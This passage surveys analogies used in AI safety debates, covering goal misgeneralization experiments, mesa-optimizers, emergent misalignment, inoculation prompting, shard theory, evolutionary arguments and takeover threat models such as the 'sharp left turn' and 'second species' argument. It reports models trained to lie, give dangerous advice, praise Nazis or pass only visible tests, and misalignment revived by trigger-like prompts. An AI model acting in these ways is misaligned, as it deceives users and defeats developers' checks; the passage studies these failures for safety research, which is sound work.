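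Hinton's comparison with a mother and her baby is comforting only if the mother has a strong, lasting disposition to care for someone helpless. An adoptive mother can be just as devoted, so a genetic tie isn't required, and a hamster that has just given birth sometimes eats her young, so motherhood isn't enough. Human parents generally have this disposition, and evolution had a large part in producing it. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have it. Hinton proposes that developers train them to have it, but doesn't claim that they will. His comparison therefore describes what success might look like and gives one real example of a more capable being putting a less capable one first. It contains no method for training such a disposition or for telling it apart from a good imitation.

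Hinton's analogy of a mother with her baby and Cotra's analogy of a chimpanzee with a family evoke opposite feelings, but in both, the stronger party acts on dispositions it had before the weaker party could influence it. The mother's kindness doesn't come from the baby treating her well, and treating the chimpanzee well doesn't make it safe for the family.

### Barnett's picture of AI "born" among us

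Barnett's post against analogies included his own picture of future AIs. He expected them to be "born directly into our society" and shaped by us to fill "largely human-shaped holes in our world". They would be numerous and everywhere, working with us and befriending hundreds of millions of people.

A commenter replied that this was an analogy too. He argued that the word "born" and the phrases after it suggest human children, which leads readers to expect that AIs will grow up decent if they spend enough time with us. If the passage had first described AIs as incomprehensible alien minds, he said, their being everywhere and constantly "providing friendship" would have sounded sinister. He thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one because readers might mistake it for a technical argument.

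Barnett answered that he had been upfront about it. He had put the passage in its own section and presented it as a picture, and he now added a paragraph saying that it was "deliberately evocative" and not an argument. This is a fair defence of his honesty but a weaker one of the passage, because he had written in the same post that analogies often plant false pictures in people's minds whatever the speaker intends. Labelling the passage doesn't stop the word "born" from having that effect. Readers can assess some of his other claims without thinking about children, such as his predictions that customers will want AI they can trust and that regulation will increase.

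The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the practice of ruling comparisons in or out. He wrote that future AI is like aliens in some ways and like domesticated animals in others, and that what matters is whether the speaker is making a specific point or only setting a mood. Nora Belrose, one of the more optimistic AI researchers, had recently compared language models to mattresses, and Byrnes thought it would be silly to object that nobody can sleep on a language model.

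Barnett agreed with much of this but complained of a double standard. On LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, he felt he got far more pushback for comparing AIs to domesticated animals than he would for comparing them to aliens. Byrnes conceded that some readers there downvote anything insufficiently gloomy. But he thought the remedy was to stop policing comparisons with domesticated animals, and that starting to police comparisons with aliens would make things worse. He also suspected some of the pushback was disagreement with Barnett's point.

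Byrnes's rule is hard to apply to an intuition pump, because the audience may have a strong feeling but no stated point to judge. Varying the details of the analogy helps to find one. In the chimpanzee analogy, the point is roughly that training for good behaviour can leave other dispositions in place, and that a system powerful enough to act on them would be dangerous.

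## Comparisons that suggest hypotheses, judged by the research they produced

Researchers could test that point by training a model to behave well, searching for situations in which it behaves badly, and checking whether the bad behaviour comes from something left over from earlier training. The comparison with chimpanzees would have suggested the hypothesis, but testing it would not require deciding how closely an ape resembles a neural network.

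Using an analogy to suggest a hypothesis takes three steps. Somebody notices a feature of the source and guesses that AI has a counterpart. They restate the guess in terms of training data, rewards and behaviour, without mentioning the source. Then they test it on AI systems. The second step is easy to skip, but without it nobody can say what experimental result would count against the guess.

We can judge a comparison by whether the hypothesis it suggested was testable, passed its tests, and would have occurred to researchers as easily without the comparison. Passing the tests is a reason to believe the hypothesis, but a comparison can lead to useful research even if its hypothesis fails. The last of these criteria is the hardest to judge, because researchers seldom record where their ideas came from.

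### Generating a strategy and predicting a fact

Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish analogies that predict facts from analogies that generate research. Reid used an analogy to predict a fact about Mars, whereas Gamow's coding problem gave biologists a way of working.

They apply this distinction to the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 comparison of machine learning with medicine. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, relying on observed associations with little theory behind them. Machine learning models also pick up associations without a theory of which ones matter, and their workings are hard to interpret. Medical researchers deal with this problem partly through randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance.

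Ratti and Zuchowski treat London's comparison as a research strategy, which is to work out what a process like clinical testing would look like for machine learning. They don't read it as a prediction that trials must work for machine learning because it shares these features with medicine, since the features don't imply that trials work even in medicine. Doctors learned from experience that they do. A similar process for machine learning would have to deal with a tool that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms and gets worse as the virus mutates and the symptoms change. If nobody can design tests that cope with this, the strategy will have failed. Knowing that a drug is a molecule and a diagnostic tool is software isn't enough to tell whether the strategy will succeed.

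### Evolution, red doors and a coin

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used evolution to introduce a hypothesis about neural networks. Evolution selects organisms roughly for *inclusive genetic fitness*, their success in spreading their genes, including those carried by relatives. It produced human brains, which make plans to achieve their own goals, and those goals lead some people to decide not to have children. Gradient descent might likewise produce a network that searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective could differ from the one its developers used in training.

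In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. (Whether evolution makes misalignment probable is a separate question.) They also restated the worry without any organisms. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. Two objectives then fit its training equally well:

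$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reached something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both give the same score in every training maze, so the scores can't show which one the agent learned. An experimenter can find out by putting the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors.

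Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran almost exactly this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

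In another experiment they used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. They also built a game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, in which agents collect keys and earn a reward only for opening chests. An agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys collected every key in mazes where keys were plentiful, even though the extra keys were useless.

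The CoinRun result needs a baseline, because an agent can bump into the coin by chance on its way through a level. According to *CoinRun* (2023), one agent that had always trained with the coin on the right got it in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and it ran straight past coins it could have collected.

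The remedies also support the red-door explanation. Goal generalization improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In both cases, reaching the coin during training was no longer always the same as reaching the end of the level.

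Developers can't always know which levels to add. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour in a fraction $p$ of training levels, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the agent's score by $\Delta$ in each. This lowers its average score by only $p\Delta$, so if $p$ is small, training for the best average score may leave the wrong goal in place. But the agent's *regret* in those levels, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is still $\Delta$. A method that minimises the worst regret should therefore select such levels for training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising the average score allows goal misgeneralization and that approximately minimising the worst expected regret does not. In its experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, though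 they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret.

All of this concerns behaviour. An agent can run to the right without searching through plans, so CoinRun doesn't show that mesa-optimizers exist. Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a search-like planning process inside an agent that nobody had programmed to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then located much of the process. It found 59 groups of internal values that store the routes the agent and boxes will take. Erasing what these groups had carried over from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 groups cut it by 10.5%.

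Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The network's values also differ slightly from its training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for each step, but the stored values don't track the length of a route, and the network tends to choose short routes only because their segments join up sooner. It is debatable whether the network has an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally.

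The comparison with evolution partly led to this research. Hubinger and colleagues mention an older term for the same idea, "optimization daemon", which came out of discussions of humans and evolution. They wanted to replace it because it made networks sound human. But machine learning researchers also knew that some image classifiers rely on misleading features of their training pictures, and they might have arrived at the idea of goal misgeneralization from those cases without the comparison.

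### Laboratory animals and faulty models

Biologists learn about human disease from mice and fruit flies, partly because they can give the animals a disease on purpose and then test treatments. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term *model organism*, usually for an AI system they have deliberately given a fault. As with Gamow's code, the experimenters got a method from the comparison but came up with the hypotheses themselves.

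One much-studied fault is *emergent misalignment*. Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried several treatments, including diluting the bad training data with good data.

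In one trial of this treatment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a question described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another trial, insecure code made up a fifth of the data. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled its training code. Following the insecure code with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation didn't fix the problem either.

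These results come close to confirming that training a language model for good behaviour can leave other dispositions in place, which is the point people draw from the chimpanzee analogy. But the experimenters put the bad disposition there themselves, so the results don't show how often ordinary training creates one.

Biologists have good reason to expect mice to resemble people, because the two species share ancestors and most of their organs. Language models also share architectures and training methods, and emergent misalignment has appeared in models from several developers. But a fault that arises by itself in a very large model could respond to treatment differently from one that researchers induce with a narrow set of examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe their own setup as small-scale and artificial. Taufeeque and colleagues also call their Sokoban network a model organism, although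 nobody deliberately gave it a fault.

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to see whether testers find them, so the idea of building faulty systems could have arisen without the comparison to laboratory mice. The comparison may have helped more with the later work, by encouraging researchers to reproduce a fault in other models and test several remedies for it.

### Vaccination and inoculation prompting

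Dubiński and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, a treatment whose name comes from medicine. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the technique with maths questions and answers written in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained on these learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." to the training examples, the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" likewise greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of training data.

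They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising. The loss on a training example is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If the prompt already makes a Spanish answer likely, little of the training loss comes from the choice of Spanish, so gradient descent should do little to make the model more likely to answer in Spanish in general. To test this, researchers taught a model that someone called Alice answers in capitals and someone called Bob answers in Spanish. Instructions that depended on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

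Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also developed this method, in *Inoculation Prompting*, but independently of any medical theory. They started from the problem that checking a model's work properly takes a lot of effort, and proposed changing the instructions to match what the imperfect checks reward. In one experiment, a model trained on code that passed the visible test but failed others learned to cheat less when an instruction asked for such code. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, which correlated with how well it worked as an inoculation (between 0.57 and 0.90). The method can be brittle, though. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct made it much less effective.

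Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation bring back an inoculated model's misalignment, and that some prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning can too. The effect was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear. The comparison with vaccination suggests the opposite result, because a vaccine protects people best against the microbe it resembles.

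Later work has described the failure more precisely. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the network's internal values under different prompts. A prompt revives the unwanted behaviour more strongly when these values are closer to those under the inoculation instruction, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to use an invented word to confine bad behaviour. Every instruction containing the word increased misalignment, and telling the model that the word did not apply often had the same effect, though results varied widely between training runs.

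The comparison still works if the flawed training data is the infection and the added instruction is the vaccine. The model then picks up less of the bad behaviour from the data, and the comparison doesn't cover its response to later prompts. This is a reasonable way to explain the name, but it was chosen to fit what the method does. Researchers could also have reached the method without thinking about vaccines, because Betley and colleagues had already found no emergent misalignment in models whose training examples presented the insecure code as educational. Tan and colleagues interpret this finding as a kind of inoculation.

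### Human values and shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, starts from how people seem to acquire values. When a toddler enjoys some juice, the brain's reward signal strengthens whatever thoughts led to the juice, and those thoughts become a tendency to seek juice when some is within reach. The toddler doesn't start to value the signal itself. Pope and Turner call such tendencies shards. For AI, the theory suggests that training with rewards produces several drives that operate in different contexts, and that drives formed early influence which ones form later.

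Both ideas can be tested. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes and found that it pursued several goals depending on the context. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young ran a larger test of the influence of early training. They used a different comparison, drawing on theories of how animals learn associations.

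They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal, and the other 96 trained on a second goal after the first. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair. Brown and Young gave every object a score and modelled the agent's choices as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the other pairs. The training did not require such consistent preferences. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second goal.

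They explain this with a model in which training raises the value of a goal's features until the total reaches a ceiling. Suppose, for simplicity, that colour and shape count equally, every feature starts at 0 and the ceiling is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies 0.5, so red and ring split the remaining 0.5. Red ends at 0.75 and ring at 0.25, while cross stays at 0.5. If the first goal had been a black cross, ring would have reached 0.5. The old feature therefore keeps its value, the shared feature gains, and the new feature gains less than it would have without the overlap, as Brown and Young observed. Animals behave similarly. A rat that has learned that a tone predicts a shock learns little about a light later added to the tone.

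These findings fit shard theory's claim about early values, but the order of training mattered less than one might expect from the theory. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignored the order did almost as well. Their tests also provide little evidence about whether drives depend on context, because every test was a maze with two objects.

Of the four comparisons, vaccination seems to have contributed least to research, even though inoculation prompting is useful enough that Anthropic has adopted it in training. The comparison gave the method a good name but, taken as a prediction, is wrong about where the method is weak. The comparison with human value formation contributed more because it suggested specific claims about what training produces, although the study of animal learning led to some of the same experiments.

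### Predictions and matches found afterwards

It is much easier to find parallels once the facts are known. In an online debate about whether evolution predicts anything about AI apart from doom, one contributor listed about a dozen phenomena that evolution and machine learning share. They included these:

| In evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| A species adapts to one niche and does badly elsewhere | A model *overfits*, doing well on its training examples and badly on new ones |
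| A species in a new environment loses structures that were useful in the old one | A model that trains on a second task often forgets the first |
| Mutation rates work best within a broad middle range | So do learning rates, the size of each step in gradient descent |
| Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics | Models that train on inputs designed to fool them become harder to fool |
| Resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics | Models that are harder to fool generally perform worse overall |

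Researchers can test every row, and the parallels mostly hold. But machine learning researchers already knew these facts when the contributor wrote the list, so the list is weak evidence that the comparison with evolution would have led anyone to them.

A critic pointed out that developers usually reduce the learning rate as training goes on, and said he knew of nothing similar in evolution. The list's author replied that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per unit of DNA, so "someone clever could have predicted it". Perhaps, but he made the connection only after the critic supplied the fact about learning rates. He then asked whether a falling learning rate still helps when a model isn't becoming more complex. A yes would count against his explanation, so asking this was a better use of the comparison than the list was.

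The critic thought the brain analogy had a better record than the evolution analogy. Convolutional networks, which process images, borrowed from studies of vision, and the hippocampus inspired a technique in which agents learn from stored experiences. He knew of no comparable technique inspired by evolution. He didn't mention evolutionary algorithms, which copy mutation and selection directly, but these are mostly an alternative to gradient descent and don't explain how it works. The list's author reasonably replied that researchers publish new network designs but seldom publish general expectations, so the record may understate how useful the evolution analogy is.

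Goal misgeneralization is a stronger case than anything in the table. Hubinger and colleagues described the red doors in 2019, before Langosco and colleagues reported their mazes. The 2019 paper claimed only that an agent *might* learn to seek red things, so the experiments confirmed that this could happen but didn't test a forecast of how often it would.

### Tuning forks and atoms

The nineteenth-century comparison of atoms to tuning forks prompted useful research even though it was wrong. A glowing gas gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. Musical instruments also produce particular frequencies, and the overtones of a string are whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists looked for similar patterns in the lines.

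In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney found one. Three of hydrogen's four main visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were overtones of a single note. The match is real, but it has another cause. The frequencies of the four lines are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{n^2} \qquad \text{for } n = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

which is equivalent to a formula that the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer published in 1885. Multiplying the results by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Three are whole numbers because of the arithmetic of small squares, and the line at 30.24 doesn't fit. Quantum theory later explained that an atom gives off light when it drops from one energy level to another, and that the frequency depends on the gap between the levels.

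The hypothesis was testable, and physicists would hardly have looked for overtones in light without thinking of sound. The only criterion it failed was survival. Looking for numerical patterns in the lines was a good idea, and Balmer's formula became an important clue to the structure of the atom. But in 1871 a physicist could have cited a growing research programme and three matching lines as evidence that atoms vibrate like musical instruments, even though the line that didn't match would have been a better guide.

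## Humans and chimpanzees as existence proofs

Stoney's three lines could support the idea of vibrating atoms only if atoms resembled musical instruments in the right way. An existence proof needs much less resemblance. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a 1976 passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. He thought animal intelligence should likewise make us confident of building intelligent machines "in short order". Birds do show that flight is possible, even though aeroplanes differ from them in many ways. But they didn't show how soon people would fly, and Leonardo da Vinci was studying their flight four centuries before the Wright brothers took off.

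### What a single case can refute

Suppose somebody argues that AI will never have some ability G because AI is F, and nothing that is F can have G. One real thing that is F and has G refutes the argument:

$$\exists x\,\big(F(x)\land G(x)\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\forall x\,\big(F(x)\rightarrow\neg G(x)\big)$$

In Moravec's example, F is being heavier than air and G is flying. Birds refute the argument that a machine can't fly because it is heavier than air. They don't prove that a machine can fly, since something else might keep it on the ground, such as a weak engine. They also don't show how common flight is among things heavier than air, most of which don't fly.

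Anyone who offers such a case therefore has to name F, the description that fits both the familiar case and AI. If F is very broad, such as being made of matter, it certainly fits AI, but few people hold the sweeping claim that the case refutes. If F is narrow, such as being a neural network trained by gradient descent, the refutation would be much more interesting, but F doesn't fit humans or chimpanzees.

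### Human brains and the people who study them

Human brains are physical systems, and people use them to farm, do physics and run governments. This refutes the claim that no physical system could have intelligence this general, so being physical does not rule it out for computers. A doubter could still argue that digital computers lack something brains have, as Searle did about understanding.

The philosopher David Chalmers also used the evolution of human intelligence to forecast AI. As Shulman and Bostrom set out his reasoning, evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so people can probably do the same before long. This assumes that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our existence doesn't show that this assumption is true.

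They compare two possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. In both, everyone who studies their own planet's history finds that intelligence evolved there, because planets without intelligence have nobody to study them. This is an *observation selection effect*. We would find that intelligence evolved here however hard that was, so the finding can't by itself show that it was easy. The existence proof still holds, though, since a single case is enough to show that something is possible.

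Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. On the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so once you learn it, heads and tails are equally likely.

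The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favors easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers like us. This would outweigh even evidence that made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable, which some people will find hard to accept.

Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but not elsewhere on the family tree. Other branches can therefore provide evidence that this selection effect doesn't distort. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools too. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, without training. The path from a primitive nervous system to a fairly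 clever animal was therefore probably not extremely hard. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once, or the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

Timing provides more evidence. Call a step in evolution *hard* if it would normally take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$, so planets that succeed tend to do so late. Earth succeeded with roughly 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years to spare. If there were seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that would finish at least that early is

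$$\left(\frac{5.5-1.1}{5.5}\right)^{7}\approx 0.21$$

which matches the 21% that the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With hundreds of hard steps, the share would be practically zero. Hard steps also tend to spread out over the habitable period, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for two to fall in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one did.

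Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect doesn't severely weaken the evolutionary argument, although without the self-indication assumption the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. Even if intelligence evolves easily, that doesn't tell us when engineers will build it. They estimated that simulating the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within a year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ calculations per second, when the fastest supercomputer at the time managed $10^{16}$. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Confidence in the engineers therefore requires other evidence, and forecasters can now look at what AI developers have achieved since 2012.

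### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged are about a thousandth of Earth's habitable lifetime. The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in structure, but only humans have vaccines and nuclear weapons. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Yudkowsky and others take this as a sign that intelligence may have a "secret sauce", and that a system which acquires it can advance very quickly.

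The comparison between humans and chimpanzees refutes the claim that modest changes to a learning system can bring only modest gains in power. It is harder to say what counts as a modest change in AI. Six million years of mutation have no obvious equivalent in parameters or dollars. The obvious equivalent of a tripling in brain size is a tripling in parameters, but GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between an ape and a civilisation.

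The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in 2018, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argued that natural selection did not primarily favour designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture in chimpanzees, because their success depends very little on these abilities. It would be no surprise if simple changes could improve the abilities enormously. Natural selection also can't favour skills for their future use to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they should get a good deal of use out of systems well short of human level and see no sudden jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff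 Speeds*, Christiano still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise to powerful AI.

Ngo thought Christiano's reply depended on two claims. He gave a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He expected researchers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction, so that a breakthrough could bring a lot of progress at once. A commenter pointed out that these numbers imply about an 85% chance that Christiano's reply fails ($1 - 0.5 \times 0.3$, if the claims are independent). Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he doubted that the two claims covered the whole question.

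Culture may also become useful rather abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill survives for about $1/(1-p)$ copies on average. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20, so a small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much a group retains. Another commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so each skill might have its own threshold while the number of skills a group can pass on rises smoothly. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

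Christiano's strongest defender in the comments compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it fast. Anyone who tested only his algebra would see a sudden leap, though his physics had improved steadily for years. Similarly, the leap in human culture may reflect what selection favoured at each stage rather than a sudden change in minds. To separate the two explanations, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like ours, while the defender expected smoother progress.

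### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares made the human case central to a forecast. He predicted that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering and can threaten the world. He called this the "sharp left turn". People reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering, and he expected that AI wouldn't need training for its most impressive feats either. He also predicted that the AI's good behaviour would fail to carry over, and supported this by comparing human goals with genetic fitness.

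Soares imagined a critic who says that some larger organisation, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could keep the new one in check. He answered with "the one real example of intelligence being developed". Humans sharply changed the trends in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, and our machines soon far surpassed other animals. He expected critics to reply that natural selection isn't an intelligent designer, or that culture explains the jump, and he chose not to argue those points.

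Soares also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the example of humans. Many different training tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so training should keep pulling systems towards general ability, and nothing pulls as strongly towards the goals developers want. Anyone can assess this claim by studying how networks generalise. He admitted that, inconveniently, he expected little further warning before the turn. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds without a sharp turn, but he couldn't yet say which thresholds.

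### Pope's bottleneck

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, took up the reply about culture and put numbers on it. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it has learned dies with it, and natural selection then changes the species' genes slightly. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. That comes to

$$2 \times 20 \times 365 \times 24 \times 3600 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

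updates for every step that evolution takes. Once people could teach their children, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation is crude, because nobody knows how much one brain update is worth beside one generation of selection. But if it is too high by a factor of 100, culture is still 1,000 times faster.

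On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly, and the sudden gain came from getting past a bottleneck. Pope argued that AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of running billions of steps of learning and then throwing the results away. He doubted that all of OpenAI's work on tuning GPT-4's design had used as much computing power as the final run, let alone a billion times more. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the old one that reusing the old model's training would save comparatively little.

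Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data much faster than human scientists do. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance, since researchers can experiment with early versions of both. He also concluded that if the mechanism behind the human jump doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

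That goes a little too far. Even if Pope is right about the mechanism, human history shows that a learner's power can rise sharply when it begins to accumulate what it learns. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether AI systems already keep most of what they could learn.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that they don't. Pope's explanation covers how people generate and transmit ideas, and language models are good at that. But Byrnes thinks progress also requires selecting the better ideas and building on them without limit. If you lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. AlphaZero, a chess program, could also improve just by running for longer, because it could check every game against the rules. People manage this even in subjects with no automatic checker,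 by judging whether ideas make sense.

When Byrnes wrote, the publicly available models could often spot a bad idea during a conversation, but doing so didn't change their parameters. He contrasted this with science, where textbooks drop discredited ideas and the next generation learns from the corrected version. If he is right, AI had its own bottleneck, and removing it could bring another rapid gain. His claim is about the models of that time and wouldn't apply to one that reliably learned from its own corrections.

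Byrnes also denies that humanity's jump was a single event that ended once culture got going. He expects that a visitor who returned in another 100,000 years would be even more astonished than a visitor from 100,000 years ago would be today. He also rejects Pope's suggestion that new data would be the main limit on an AI's knowledge, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

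Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof but, like Pope, thinks it differs too much from AI training to show how likely a particular outcome is. He bets that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run. He and Pope disagree mostly about what AI systems lack, which people can investigate without settling what happened to apes.

### Gorillas and the second species

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the *gorilla problem*. A speaker in a Big Think video observed that humans never conspired against gorillas but don't care about them enough. The case therefore shows that a less capable group can be in danger even when nobody means it any harm.

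Ngo makes a similar comparison in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) and calls it the "second species" argument. If people build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and these AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to the premise that advanced AI would be like a second and more powerful species, and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes it as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

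The obvious reply is that gorillas did not design humans. No gorilla chose what human infants would find rewarding, tested early humans for kindness to apes, or could have decided not to produce humans. AI developers can do the equivalent of all these things. This disanalogy is serious because human aims developed without any regard for gorillas, and that is what made life dangerous for them.

But the ability to influence an AI's goals only helps if developers use it successfully. Ngo's summary of the argument includes the premises that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, and that our existing tools for shaping AI goals are inadequate. The gorillas' situation shows what can happen to the weaker party if all three premises are true, but it isn't evidence for any of them. Even then, dependence doesn't have to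 mean extinction, since some people protect gorillas, though the gorillas have no control over this.

### From possibility to forecast

Each case needs a further premise before it can support a forecast, and each premise is about AI or the people building it.

| Case | Description that AI would share | Claim the case refutes | Further premise for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brains | A physical system | No physical system can have general intelligence | Developers can find a design that works with the time and computing power they have |
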